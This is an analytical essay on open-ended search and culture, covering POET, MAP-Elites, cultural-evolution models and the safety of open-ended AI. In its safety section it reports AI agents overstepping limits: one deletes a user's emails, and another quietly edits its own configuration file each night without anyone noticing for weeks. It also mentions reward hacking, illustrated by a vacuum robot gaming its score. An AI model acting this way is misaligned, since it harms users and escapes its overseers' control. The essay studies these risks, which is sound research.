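A population can build on earlier results for generations and still stop improving, as homing pigeons do once a pair has found the shortest way home. Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that other species also accumulate culture, and that human culture differs in its open-ended range.

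Morgan and Feldman compared human culture with animal cultures, with epigenetic inheritance, in which parents pass on chemical marks that alter how genes work without changing the DNA sequence, and with parental effects, in which a parent's condition or care shapes the young. They concluded that cumulative change and faithful copying are not unique to human culture, so neither is likely to explain why humans became so dominant. After weighing seven other explanations, they settled on the range of forms that human culture can take.

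Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives some evidence of accumulation in animals. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex. A young leafcutter ant queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and after millions of years the colonies' fungus differs genetically from wild fungus. The ants are a better example of accumulation than of culture, because it is the fungus that changes and the ants don't have to learn the change from each other.

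Morgan says of human culture that "it can accumulate but then it never has to stop". Morgan suggests that animal traditions stop accumulating because animals can't easily imagine long sequences or subgoals. People can nest steps inside steps almost indefinitely. For example, making a child's breakfast involves fetching the pots, adding ingredients in the right order, cooking and serving, and each of these has steps of its own.

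Both halves of this are open to objection. If apes reinvent their techniques, as Tennie and colleagues argue, much of the supposed accumulation in apes would be an illusion. Borg and colleagues mention work suggesting that the same may hold for some birds and whales. The proposed mechanism may not be unique to humans. According to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Chimps organize behaviors too* (2024), which appeared a month after Morgan and Feldman's paper, chimpanzees also organise actions in nested chunks. The human advantage would then have to lie in how deep the nesting can go.

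It is also hard to show that something never has to stop. For technology, the evidence is only that it has not stopped yet.

### Bounded by the learner or by the problem

Borg and colleagues treat accumulation and boundedness as separate properties. Evolution is bounded when a population has little or no ability to pass traits on, retain them or produce modifications. It is unbounded when the population has those abilities and the environment provides material for them, such as plentiful natural resources. A culture can therefore be cumulative but bounded, like the pigeons' routes. It could in principle be unbounded without being cumulative, for instance if people kept coining new nicknames and never built on old ones. They think human culture is the only known case that is both cumulative and unbounded, and that it became so within the last few hundred thousand or few million years.

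They attribute the change partly to copying know-how, helped by language and teaching, and partly to noticing properties that are useful beyond one task. A car, for example, relies on rolling objects meeting less friction than sliding ones and on some liquids releasing energy when they burn. People can use both properties in many other devices.

Either the learner or the problem can limit accumulation. Better teaching would not help pigeons that already fly the shortest route, and richer surroundings might do little for apes that cannot copy know-how. Search algorithms have both kinds of limit.

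### A definition that depends on the observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what a system produces. The system makes a sequence of artefacts, X₁, X₂ and so on, such as pictures, programs or trained walkers. An observer who has seen the artefacts up to time t builds a statistical model to predict a later artefact, X_T. The loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong the prediction is, and E[ ] means the average over any randomness in the system.

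The system shows novelty if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Here the observer has stopped learning at time t. For every artefact produced after t, a less predictable one must follow at some later time T′.

The system is learnable if

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This time the artefact to be predicted stays the same, and an observer who has seen the history up to the later time t′ must predict it better than one who has seen it only up to t. A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable.

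A finite grid that fills up fails the test of novelty because an observer's prediction errors eventually stop growing. Suppose an archive has four cells and each artefact is the number of full cells, so the sequence runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 and so on. If an observer stops learning after the second artefact and keeps predicting 2, its errors on the following artefacts are 1, 2, 2, 2 and so on, never exceeding 2.

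Television noise also fails on novelty, even though nobody can predict any particular picture. If every dot is equally likely to be dark or bright, an observer can learn those odds, and after that no later picture is harder to predict on average than any other. To get a system that fails on learnability, Hughes and colleagues add a remote control that keeps switching the set to an arbitrary new kind of noise. Each channel may surprise the observer, but having watched nine channels doesn't help to predict the tenth, so E[ℓ(9, 10)] is no lower than E[ℓ(1, 10)]. (If the remote drew from a fixed list of channels, the observer could eventually learn the list.)

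Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs unpredictable but learn nothing from them, an engineering student would find them surprising and learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might not be surprised. The observer must choose the loss in advance, without knowing the system. Otherwise they could ignore the artefacts, make up more interesting ones and call the system open-ended.

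Memory can also limit accumulation. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in a sensible order will keep finding surprising material that earlier articles help explain, until they start to forget what they have read. For example, a reader who no longer remembers what a derivative is will find the article on the chain rule harder. Hughes and colleagues infer that human technology stays open-ended for humans only because people compress knowledge into a form their collective memory can hold.

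No finite run can establish novelty in this strict sense, because the definition requires every artefact to be followed eventually by a less predictable one. Hughes and colleagues therefore also allow for systems that are open-ended up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty starts to level off after about a month of training, which they take as its horizon. They also count POET as open-ended for a while. Its mutations produce unexpected courses, but each mutation is small, so a course's ancestors are a good guide to what it looks like. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off once its walkers can cross every terrain it can generate.

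The definition does not make improvement a requirement, so in this respect it is closer to the minimal definition of cumulative culture than to the one that requires better performance.

### Counting new problems

Wang and colleagues tracked the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS), rather than anyone's predictions, in Enhanced POET, the 2020 version of POET that generates its landscapes with neural networks. A landscape counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy when created, judged against every walker from the run so far, including archived ones, and if some walker eventually solves it.

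Suppose the program proposes five landscapes. An archived walker can already cross one easily, and every walker fails badly on another, so neither counts. The other three pass, but walkers later solve only two of them, so the count rises by two. Testing against archived walkers excludes reinvented challenges that the system mastered long ago, and requiring a solution excludes landscapes that no walker could cross.

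The count can never fall, so the question is whether it keeps rising. Wang and colleagues plotted the median count from five runs of each version over 60,000 iterations. The two curves were similar at first. The original POET's curve flattened after about 20,000 iterations, while the enhanced version's rose in nearly a straight line to the end, with a slightly gentler slope after 30,000. They attribute the gentler slope to harder landscapes, where a walker needs more training before the program uses the landscape to create new ones.

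They blame the original's plateau on its narrow range of obstacles. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the enhanced version also had a new measure of novelty and stricter transfers. The count also treats all successes alike, so a landscape that requires an entirely new gait adds one, the same as a slightly more awkward hill.

Wang and colleagues expect the enhanced curve to flatten too, once their simple world contains nothing new that a two-legged walker could physically cross. They attribute this expected limit to the domain and call the algorithm "arguably unbounded". But the algorithm needs a domain to run in, so testing that claim would require a much richer one.

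### Optimization traps

A culture can also stop accumulating because its solutions are too good. Winters (2019), in *Escaping optimization traps*, modelled how this might happen and how exaptation helps prevent it. He describes adaptation as a search for a better solution to a given problem, and exaptation as a search for a new problem that an existing solution could serve. Gutenberg, for instance, based his printing press on the screw-driven wine press. The cavity magnetron was once a vital part of radar sets and now heats food in microwave ovens.

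In the model, each of 100 agents has a problem and a solution, both written as strings of zeros and ones. The fit between them depends on how many single-digit insertions, deletions or substitutions are needed to turn one into the other. In the simplest reading of the measure, that number is divided by the length of the longer string to give a distance. A solution of 0100 to the problem 0101 needs one edit out of four digits, so its distance is 0.25.

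At each step an agent considers its current solution, a few small changes to it and a solution copied from another agent. The strength of optimization, λ, sets how often the agent picks the best fit rather than a random option. If the distance is above the exploration threshold, Θ, the agent then moves to a neighbouring problem, which differs by one digit. With a distance of 0.25, an agent moves on if Θ is 0.2 and stays if Θ is 0.4, so a lower threshold means more exploration. After ten steps every agent dies and a new one inherits its solution. A run lasts 100 generations.

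When λ was 1, so that agents always chose the best fit, change soon stopped. Agents started with problems only two digits long, which were easy to solve almost perfectly, and an agent with a nearly perfect solution had no reason to move. The population therefore settled on simple solutions. A low threshold of 0.2 did not prevent this.

With the same threshold and λ at 0.6, solutions kept getting longer, less regular and more varied. Agents often chose poorly fitting solutions, which pushed them on to new problems. Some of these were longer and harder to solve well, so the agents kept moving, but they still optimized enough to keep up with the growing difficulty. When the threshold rose to 0.6, agents settled for worse fits, exploration slowed, and complexity eventually levelled off.

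Copying from others had opposite effects at different stages. Early on, it spread good solutions quickly, which helped trap the population. In the runs that kept growing, most early gains came from agents' own changes. Later, the problems became so hard that one small change seldom improved a solution, and agents increasingly relied on copying. When Winters removed copying within a generation, solutions stayed far simpler. He calls it a conundrum that such copying has to be held back for open-ended growth to begin but is central to keeping it going. The pattern resembles Derex and Boyd's experiment, in which groups that shared everything from the start progressed fastest at first and then got stuck.

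Copying in this model also tends to simplify a solution and lose some information, yet growth continues. Winters takes this as evidence against the view that accumulation depends on highly faithful copying.

Unlike an archive, an agent in Winters's model holds only one solution to one problem. It has to abandon the old use to try a new one, and it does so only when the old use is going badly, so a good solution can trap it. Real exaptations don't always require giving up the old use. Shipbuilders could hang rudders on iron hinges without anyone removing them from doors. In MAP-Elites, too, a parent keeps its cell while its mutated copy takes another, so even a very good solution can be the source of a goal switch. An archive can therefore avoid this trap without optimizing any less. It can still get stuck if it runs out of problems, which doesn't happen to Winters's agents because their strings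 can always grow.

### Problems that change along with the solutions

Winters's agents wander through a set of problems that exists independently of them. Societies also create problems. A society that depends on fire, for example, has to find fuel, let out smoke and keep the fire from spreading. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, built a model in which a society's techniques and its problems both evolve. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, apply the same model to culture in general and report the same main results.

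One string of digits, C, stands for everything the society knows and makes. Another, S, is its search space, meaning its needs, problems and goals. Effectiveness, E, is 1 when the strings match and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The society's resources are

R = (length of S) × E − (length of C) × (1 − E)

A society can gain more in a larger search space, but a large, ill-suited culture also takes more resources to maintain. If both strings have ten digits and effectiveness E is 0.8, the society gains 8 − 2 = 6 units, enough for six attempted changes in the next step. With 100 digits and the same E, it gains 60 units. If E falls to 0.4 with ten digits, it loses 2 units, drawn from an initial reserve of 100.

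Each attempted change removes, flips or adds a random digit in one of the strings. The society always adopts changes that improve effectiveness. It adopts other changes with probability 1 − η if they are to its culture and 1 − λ if they are to its search space, so high values of η and λ mean strong selection. This λ applies to the problems, unlike the λ in the 2019 model. Winters and Charbonneau ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, for up to 10,000 steps.

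About 98% of runs ended because the society ran out of resources. Under weak selection, the culture and its problems diverged and the society soon collapsed. Under very strong selection, with both settings at 0.99, societies survived longest on average, but most remained simple, with strings of about 11 digits. This resembles an optimization trap, since the strings fitted each other so well that few changes could improve the match. Runs were most likely to last the full 10,000 steps with selection set to 0.95 for culture and 0.80 for the search space, but only 11.4% of runs at those settings did so.

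Survival also depended on which string was under strong selection. With strong selection on culture and almost none on the search space, some societies survived by adapting their techniques to their changing problems. In the reverse case, societies adjusted their goals to suit techniques that changed almost at random, and none lasted to the end.

Winters and Charbonneau identify three conditions for open-ended growth. First, random changes must keep disturbing the match between culture and problems, though selection must be stronger. Second, selection must favour additions, which it tends to do because there are more ways to lengthen a string than to shorten or alter it. Third, resources must grow so that the society can try more changes and find the useful additions.

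The 98% figure averages over every combination of settings that Winters and Charbonneau chose to test, so it doesn't estimate how often real societies fail. Their model also assumes that a bigger search space always offers proportionally more resources. They criticise earlier models for being biased towards endless growth, and their own doesn't assume that every addition is an improvement, but it still guarantees that expansion can be beneficial. They acknowledge that new needs don't always bring new resources.

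### What stops an archive, and what language models change

In POET, as in this model, problems and solutions shape each other. But a society in the model can try more changes as it succeeds, while POET's computing resources don't grow with its walkers' success. Harder landscapes take longer to solve, and Enhanced POET has to test each new one on a growing number of current and archived walkers, so progress can slow for lack of computation long before the possible landscapes run out. The learner can also limit progress. AdA levelled off partly because of the size of its neural network, and a larger network could handle a wider range of tasks.

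Language models can loosen the limits of a fixed encoding the most. When they write tasks as code, as in Faldor and colleagues' program, the tasks are limited instead by the simulator and by the range of ideas the model generates. Training on those tasks still takes a lot of compute.

Fixed features are a similar case. A language model can identify an interesting task that fits no predefined category, so the archive no longer needs a grid. But the model's criteria for what is interesting come from its training data and stay the same throughout the run unless somebody retrains the model.

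Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot be open-ended by itself, because an observer who has learned to predict the dataset will eventually find nothing new in the model's output. They thought developers could get around this by retraining the model on new data, or by having it combine ideas from material in its prompt while something outside the model checks whether the results are valid. An archive can supply changing material for the prompt, but it can't check the results.

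Since then, models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, so training on existing human work did not limit them to repeating it. This fits the exception Hughes and colleagues allowed, because a proof checker can supply the outside test. These proofs do not show whether the discoveries can continue indefinitely.

The evaluator may therefore be the hardest limit to remove. A proof checker works as well on the thousandth theorem as on the first, though it doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth proving. Few fields outside mathematics have an evaluator as reliable, and in Faldor and colleagues' study people often disagreed with the automatic success check even on fairly simple tasks. A language model can propose harder tasks almost without end, but the archive can build on the results only if an evaluator can still distinguish success from failure.

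## How far can anyone predict what an open-ended search will produce?

Many generations can separate a designer's decisions about a search from its final results. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) examines how those results can drift from what the designer wanted. The paper uses "open-ended search" for any process meant to keep innovating, whether or not it is evolutionary, and concentrates on searches that produce agents.

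### Three levels of incentives

The designer's ideal objective is what they want, including the usually unstated wish to do no harm. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents also have their own incentives, which may differ from both.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with biological evolution, treating it as if somebody had set it up to produce a beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which bacteria do without any intelligence, so from the start it had no obvious connection to that aim. There is also a gap between the incentive and what people want. People do not try to have as many children as possible. They feel hunger and sexual desire, which led their ancestors to eat and reproduce. But where food is plentiful, hunger can lead to obesity, and birth control lets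 people satisfy desire without reproducing.

The reward can differ from the goal in ordinary optimization too. A robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dirt might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly, but its designer was trying to make the score reflect the goal. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a hypothesis that rewarding one thing will eventually produce another. POET's rules, for example, allowed a walker to learn to stand up among stumps and then take over the flat course, but didn't call for it.

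For this reason, Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy rather than the designer of a product. A car maker can specify and inspect a car, while a regulator sets the rules under which other people decide what to make. The regulator may know roughly what a tax will discourage without knowing which companies will exist in 20 years.

Tighter rules may also prevent useful discoveries. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, an agency assigns scientists their work and restricts what they share. The second society may never develop the technology, while the first may also publish better ways to make weapons. The researchers do not claim to know how to get most of the benefit with little of the risk.

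### Tame foxes and cane toads

Human interventions in nature have had both predictable and unpredictable results. People turned wolves into dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without affecting the problem they were meant to solve.

These cases differ in how much people controlled. The fox breeders could observe the trait they wanted and choose the parents in every generation, but nobody chose which toads bred once the toads were loose. An archive algorithm is more like the fox farm, since a program picks every parent by a written rule and an operator can stop the program. However, the breeders knew which trait they wanted, while the operator of an archive may not know what to select for.

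The foxes are therefore better evidence that people can reshape what evolution has already produced than that they can predict what it will produce. Ecoffet and colleagues similarly conclude that the products of an open-ended process can respond well to later shaping.

### When agents depart from the incentives

Researchers in AI safety mostly try to prevent agents from acquiring goals that differ from the intended ones, but Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that different goals may sometimes be desirable. They think nearly everything of moral worth came from people going beyond evolution's incentives. Human reason presumably evolved because it helped people survive, but people also use it to question their desires and build institutions that serve other ends. A society that cared only about maximizing reproduction would eliminate much of its art, justice and love as inefficient.

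The main objection is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's ability and its goals can vary independently. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that turns all available resources into paperclips. It could understand that its goal is trivial and pursue it anyway. Humans show that an agent can outgrow the incentives that shaped it, but they don't show that a different kind of agent would do so, or that the result would be good.

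The human case is also hard to judge because people assess the outcome using values that the same process gave them. If there are objective moral truths, capable agents might be more likely to converge on them, but philosophers disagree about whether there are any. A designer therefore has little reason to count on a favourable departure, even if one is possible.

### Certifying products that do not exist yet

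In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research must come before open-ended AI agents are deployed. They treat safety as a property of everything a system will produce, so testing only what it produces now is not enough.

Let h(A) be the harm a product A would do, and let Mₜ stand for what an observer has learned by time t. The observer's estimate of the risk from a later product, made at time t′, is

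Rₜ(Aₜ′) = E[h(Aₜ′) | Mₜ]

where E[ ] is again an average, here over what the observer is uncertain about. A product is acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than a threshold, ε. A certificate issued at time t fails if

there are later times t′ < t* with Rₜ(Aₜ′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aₜ*) > ε

Suppose the highest acceptable risk from a coding agent is 1. An inspector estimates the risk from the next version at 0.2 and approves the system, but the estimate for the version 50 steps later would be 3. The approval was reasonable for the next version but does not cover the later one.

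This formula defines a failure but does not prove that one will happen. It is also narrower than the problem Sheth and colleagues describe. Both estimates use what the observer knows at time t, so an observer who calculated the risk of every future product would already see that the later one exceeds the threshold. The more worrying case is when every estimate at time t looks acceptable but a later product turns out to be dangerous.

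They give a parallel formula for alignment, replacing harm with a measure of how far a product departs from human values. They acknowledge that deriving this kind of failure requires some account of what people value, in addition to novelty and learnability, the two conditions in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness.

They argue more broadly that open-ended systems are intrinsically unpredictable, which limits anyone's ability to anticipate harm. Control becomes difficult because the agent and its environment both change, so guidance that worked earlier may stop working. Alignment becomes a problem of the whole process, since values can shift over time and individually harmless components may do harm together. Small changes can also cascade, which makes it hard to reproduce a result or trace its cause.

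Two of their examples involve OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent act on a user's accounts. One agent reportedly began deleting a user's emails after the system condensed its memory to save space and lost an instruction to ask first. Another reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The second is a better example of a certificate going out of date, because the agent had changed since it was set up. The first was a memory fault that could happen in a system with no tendency to innovate. Sheth and colleagues present both as early signs of the problem, not as fully open-ended systems.

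Their point about tracing causes is weaker for many archive algorithms, because a program that draws all its random numbers from a recorded starting value, or seed, can often repeat a run exactly, and an archive can store the parent of every entry. A search that calls a commercial language model is harder to repeat. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) uses "reproducibility" in a narrower sense, to mean how consistently a stored solution behaves when the program tests it again, not whether a second run would find the same solutions.

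### Does novelty make a search unpredictable?

The argument for unpredictability depends on Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* that researchers have many definitions of open-endedness and no agreed way to measure it. The argument may therefore not apply to systems that are open-ended in another sense.

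Under this definition, an observer who stops learning will always face a later product that is harder to predict, though it may be only slightly harder. For example, prediction errors could rise from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 and so on without ever reaching 1.

Sheth and colleagues also infer that the observer will on average assign a lower probability to the harder product, but this does not strictly follow. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what happened. Suppose the observer always gives one product a probability of 0.5, but gives another 0.9 half the time and 0.2 the other half. The second product has a higher average error (0.86 compared with 0.69) but also a higher average probability (0.55 compared with 0.5). The flaw is minor because a rising error is already a kind of unpredictability.

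A more important limitation is that the observer has stopped learning, whereas someone supervising a search would normally keep watching it. The definition's other condition, learnability, guarantees that watching longer improves the predictions, but the remaining error may still be large.

To see this, let T be the number of the product to be predicted and t the number the observer has already seen. The table shows two possible formulas for the average error, both of which satisfy the definition:

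| | Predicting the 11th after seeing 10 | Predicting the 101st after seeing 10 | Predicting the 101st after seeing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error = T − t | 1 | 91 | 1 |
| Error = T − t/2 | 6 | 96 | 51 |

In both systems, an observer who stops watching after ten products predicts the 101st badly. An observer who keeps watching can predict each new product as well as the last under the first formula, but under the second even the next product gets harder to predict, without limit. The definition therefore supports Sheth and colleagues' case against one-time certification better than it supports the claim that nobody can supervise an open-ended system as it runs.

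Good predictions still leave some risks hidden, because watching what a system does may not reveal what it has failed to explore. Hughes and colleagues give the example of programs that learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level by training against themselves. Other researchers found strategies that beat such programs and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

The formal argument that an open-ended search stays unpredictable forever does not strictly apply to a finite MAP-Elites grid, which does not meet the definition of open-endedness, or to POET, which meets it only for a time. But a safety certificate can fail well before a finite run ends, because one dangerous product after a safe one is enough to invalidate it.

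### Unpredictable details and predictable properties

In Hughes and colleagues' definition, the observer also chooses what to predict, because the measure of error reflects which features of a product the observer cares about. An observer who tries to predict the exact code of each new program may never succeed, while one who predicts only whether the program will contact an outside computer may be right every time, if the machine it runs on has no network connection. The same search could therefore be open-ended for the first observer and completely predictable for the second.

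Biologists have found a similar pattern. In *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, Orgogozo (2015) argues that individual mutations are unpredictable but some predictability emerges at higher levels over long periods. Separate species have often evolved similar traits through independent mutations in the same genes. One explanation is that a finite set of problems has a finite number of engineering solutions, an idea that *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* attributes to the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris.

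In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in a search that uses an archive. A language model wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to crash one another. In each round, MAP-Elites searched for a program that could defeat the champions of all previous rounds. The researchers ran the system 96 times, each time with a different human-written program as the first opponent.

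They then tested the champions against 317 human-written programs. Over the rounds, the champions became better all-round fighters, and their results against these opponents became more alike across the 96 runs. Their code stayed about as varied as before. But the convergence was weak. It appeared only in averages over many runs, and the trend implied that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. All the runs also used the same language model and game, which may account for some of the similarity.

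The researchers could also partly predict from a program's code, without running any battles, what share of the human-written opponents it would beat or tie. Their statistical model explained about 46% of the variation (R² = 0.461). This is impressive for a game in which a small change in code can reverse the result, but the model would be a poor safety check because a rare dangerous program could easily fall within the 54% of variation it did not explain.

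### Replaying a run

A more direct way to measure predictability is to save a search partway through, restart it many times with different random numbers, and see how often it reaches the same result. The idea comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who asked what would happen if someone replayed "life's tape" and argued that human-level intelligence would probably not evolve again.

Biologists can replay evolution in bacteria. In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 lines of *E. coli* from a single ancestor, and his laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations, according to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*. One line later evolved the ability to feed on citrate. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) describes how researchers revived the frozen samples and found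 that the later ones were more likely to evolve this ability again. Mutations that arose before the ability appeared had made it more likely to evolve.

Ferguson and Lalejini ran the same kind of experiment on an evolutionary algorithm that evolved small programs to sort numbers into those below 1,000, those above 2,000 and those in between. Of 1,000 runs, 529 never produced a program that passed more than 75% of the training cases, and only three found a perfect solution. They replayed those three runs 100 times from every generation before the solution appeared, for a total of about 37,000 replays.

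In one of the three, the chance of eventual success jumped from 1% to 40% in a single generation, but the best score stayed at 75%, so the jump was not visible in the scores. In another, the chance rose from 5% to 62% just as the best score rose from 75% to 76%. In the third, the best score rose above 75%, but the chance of success did not improve and at times fell substantially. Part of any fall may be due to the design, since every replay ended at generation 200 and those that started later had fewer generations in which to succeed.

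These results fit the idea of a stepping stone because the score was a poor guide to which moments mattered. An earlier replay study that Ferguson and Lalejini cite gives a clearer example. It used Avida, software in which programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. One harmful mutation, 26 steps before a form of learning appeared in the lineage, raised the chance of evolving it by 64 percentage points.

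But the three runs were chosen because they had succeeded, so their chances had to reach 100% at some point. Some of the 997 failures may also have had sudden improvements that did not lead to success. Replays are of little use for forecasting, because estimating a live search's chances this way would take longer than letting it finish. Researchers also need an outcome that has happened at least once, so they can't use replays to predict a kind of harm that nobody has seen.

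Other experiments with digital organisms suggest that how much history matters depends on the circumstances. In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami (2004) moved copies of evolved populations into new environments. The populations adapted quickly, but their past still affected how well they did, especially when the new environment was similar to the old one. Populations that had evolved few computational abilities in the old environment could not acquire them in the new one.

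In *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape*, Bundy (2021) varied the length of the shared history. Ten Avida populations evolved for about 65,000 generations. Bundy took one founder from each at around generation 3,000 and another at the end, then started ten new populations from every founder in each of two new environments. A longer history affected program length similarly in both environments but affected fitness differently. Even in a simple artificial world, the importance of history depended on the trait measured and the new environment.

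Knowing the starting point sometimes narrows the possibilities a great deal. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) describes 200 runs of a competition among 914 self-copying programs. In more than half the runs, the most common program at the end was descended from one of the three fittest starting programs.

Hardly any replay experiments exist for archive algorithms. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed running an open-ended search for a fixed time and then splitting it into independent copies, and noted that nobody had studied recent systems this way. Six years later, Ferguson and Lalejini were still introducing replays to the field, and their algorithm kept no archive. The Core War runs had different starting points, so they show how far separate histories converge but don't test how far copies of a single history would diverge.

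In the closest experiment, Nordmoen and colleagues gave a MAP-Elites population of robots to two other algorithms, and all three then did equally well. This resembles what Ferguson and Lalejini call an engineered replay, in which researchers change something before restarting. With an archive, researchers could delete one stored solution and see whether later successes became rarer.

*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) provides some evidence on how repeatable a language model's mutations are. In each chain, a model changed a small program 300 times in a row, and every valid change was accepted, with no selection or archive. The experiments tried 50 differently worded instructions on three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 distinct program structures and kept returning to them. Ordinary random mutation produced about 143.

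Gurkan and colleagues then repeated four of the instructions 30 times each, and each instruction produced a similar number of structures every time. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140 structures on average, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to 1.7. That difference fits the wording, but other instructions with similar meanings gave very different results. They therefore suggest running trial chains before choosing an instruction, because an instruction's effect is fairly consistent but hard to guess from its wording.

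## What can steer an open-ended search, and at what cost?

The designer of an archive algorithm writes the rules for what counts as different, what may enter the archive, which entries may reproduce, which problems the program may generate and what it deletes, but doesn't choose what the algorithm finds. Changing any of these rules steers the search. It also closes off some stepping stones, and usually nobody knows beforehand whether the search could have succeeded without them.

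### What counts as different

The behaviour descriptor determines which differences the search preserves, and any others survive only by luck. An archive that sorts pictures by brightness and by how much red they contain could fill every cell with a face, because its rules don't distinguish a face from a teapot. *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial Open-Endedness?* (2023) points out that a collection can be highly diverse in one set of features but have little diversity by other criteria that people might care about.

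People, rather than a formula, can supply the criterion. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) asks people for judgements and trains a descriptor to agree with them. When used with MAP-Elites on a standard suite of test problems, this descriptor matched what people wanted much better than one learned from the data alone, and the final solutions were more diverse by human standards. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) reports that a similar method outperformed methods that look for differences without human help and compared well with hand-written measures. The method also made the output of a text-to-image system much more varied.

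Human judgement therefore seems a workable substitute for a hand-written descriptor, and it helps most when nobody knows how to write one. But both projects aimed at variety, and a system can produce many different harmful things. A learned descriptor also leaves out any difference that the people who trained it did not notice.

Using a language model as the judge takes less human effort. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) used one to judge opinion pieces and short stories. To check the results, the co-authors and selected colleagues gave each text a quality score and a label without knowing which method had produced it. With readers chosen this way, the check provides little evidence about whether a wider public would agree. A model's preferences can also be narrow, as Earle and colleagues' rerun of Picbreeder showed.

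### What may enter

Rejecting every candidate that breaks a rule is the obvious way to enforce it, but this can discard good candidates that are easy to fix. For example, a program that designs floor plans in which every room must have a door would throw away an excellent plan with one sealed room, even if a single mutation could add the door.

*Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes a method, FI-MAP-Elites, that avoids this loss by keeping two archives. One holds the best plans that obey the rules, and the other holds plans that break them, ranked by how close they come to obeying. The program takes parents from each archive in turn and puts each child in the archive where it belongs, so the plan with the sealed room could lead to a valid one. However, half of the program's parent selections go to plans that nobody can use. It may also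 still delete a rule-breaking plan that has other merits, because it ranks such plans only by how nearly they comply.

Another option is to divide the archive's grid by how far a solution violates each constraint, as *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems* (2019) does. An engineer could then compare the cheapest bridge that meets a weight limit with the cheapest one that slightly exceeds it, to see how much the limit adds to the cost. But the search also deliberately fills cells with solutions that violate constraints, so it suits problems where an unacceptable solution does no harm as long as it stays on a computer.

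Stricter entry rules can also exclude the ancestors of a good result. A rule that admitted only improvements would have done this in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run.

Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a small distance, ε, of behaviours already known to be safe. If the set of safe behaviours never changes, the search can't go farther than ε from where it started. If people add each newly approved behaviour to the set, the search can go a long way in small steps, but somebody has to approve every step. Even then, it can reach a stepping stone more than ε from anything in the set only if a chain of approved behaviours happens to lead there.

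### Which entries may reproduce

An operator can easily reverse a change to how a program picks parents, because the change doesn't alter the stored solutions. According to *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020), picking elites at random works surprisingly well in MAP-Elites, though other rules can make the search converge faster.

*Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors* (Woolley, 2012) let people choose the parents. A user saw the paths that simulated robots took through a maze, selected promising ones and picked one of three operations. "Step" bred direct offspring from the selection. "Novelty" ran a novelty search from mutated copies and returned when it had found enough new behaviours. "Optimize" ran an ordinary search for robots that ended closer to the goal.

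Six people with experience of evolutionary algorithms each found five solutions to the medium maze and five to the hard one, versions of the mazes from the original novelty search experiments. The other methods had 30 runs per maze. The table gives the average number of robots tested before one reached the goal:

| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Human choice with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
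| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Reward for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Reward for ending near the goal | 55,066 | Solved in only 4 of 30 runs |

Human choice also saved time, even counting the time people spent deciding. The hard maze took 402 seconds on average, compared with 1,396 for novelty search alone. The resulting networks were also simpler, with an average of 0.2 hidden neurons on the medium maze, compared with 3.2.

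People could see the way through the maze, which might explain their advantage. Woolley added the reward for following the correct route to test this, and it did much worse than human choice, so knowing the route was not enough by itself. People may also have noticed things that the reward ignored, such as a robot making needless loops. However, the 30 human-guided runs came from only six people, so they are not 30 independent tests of how well people steer. The thesis also reports that human guidance sped up the search for a controller for a simulated octopus arm, a harder task.

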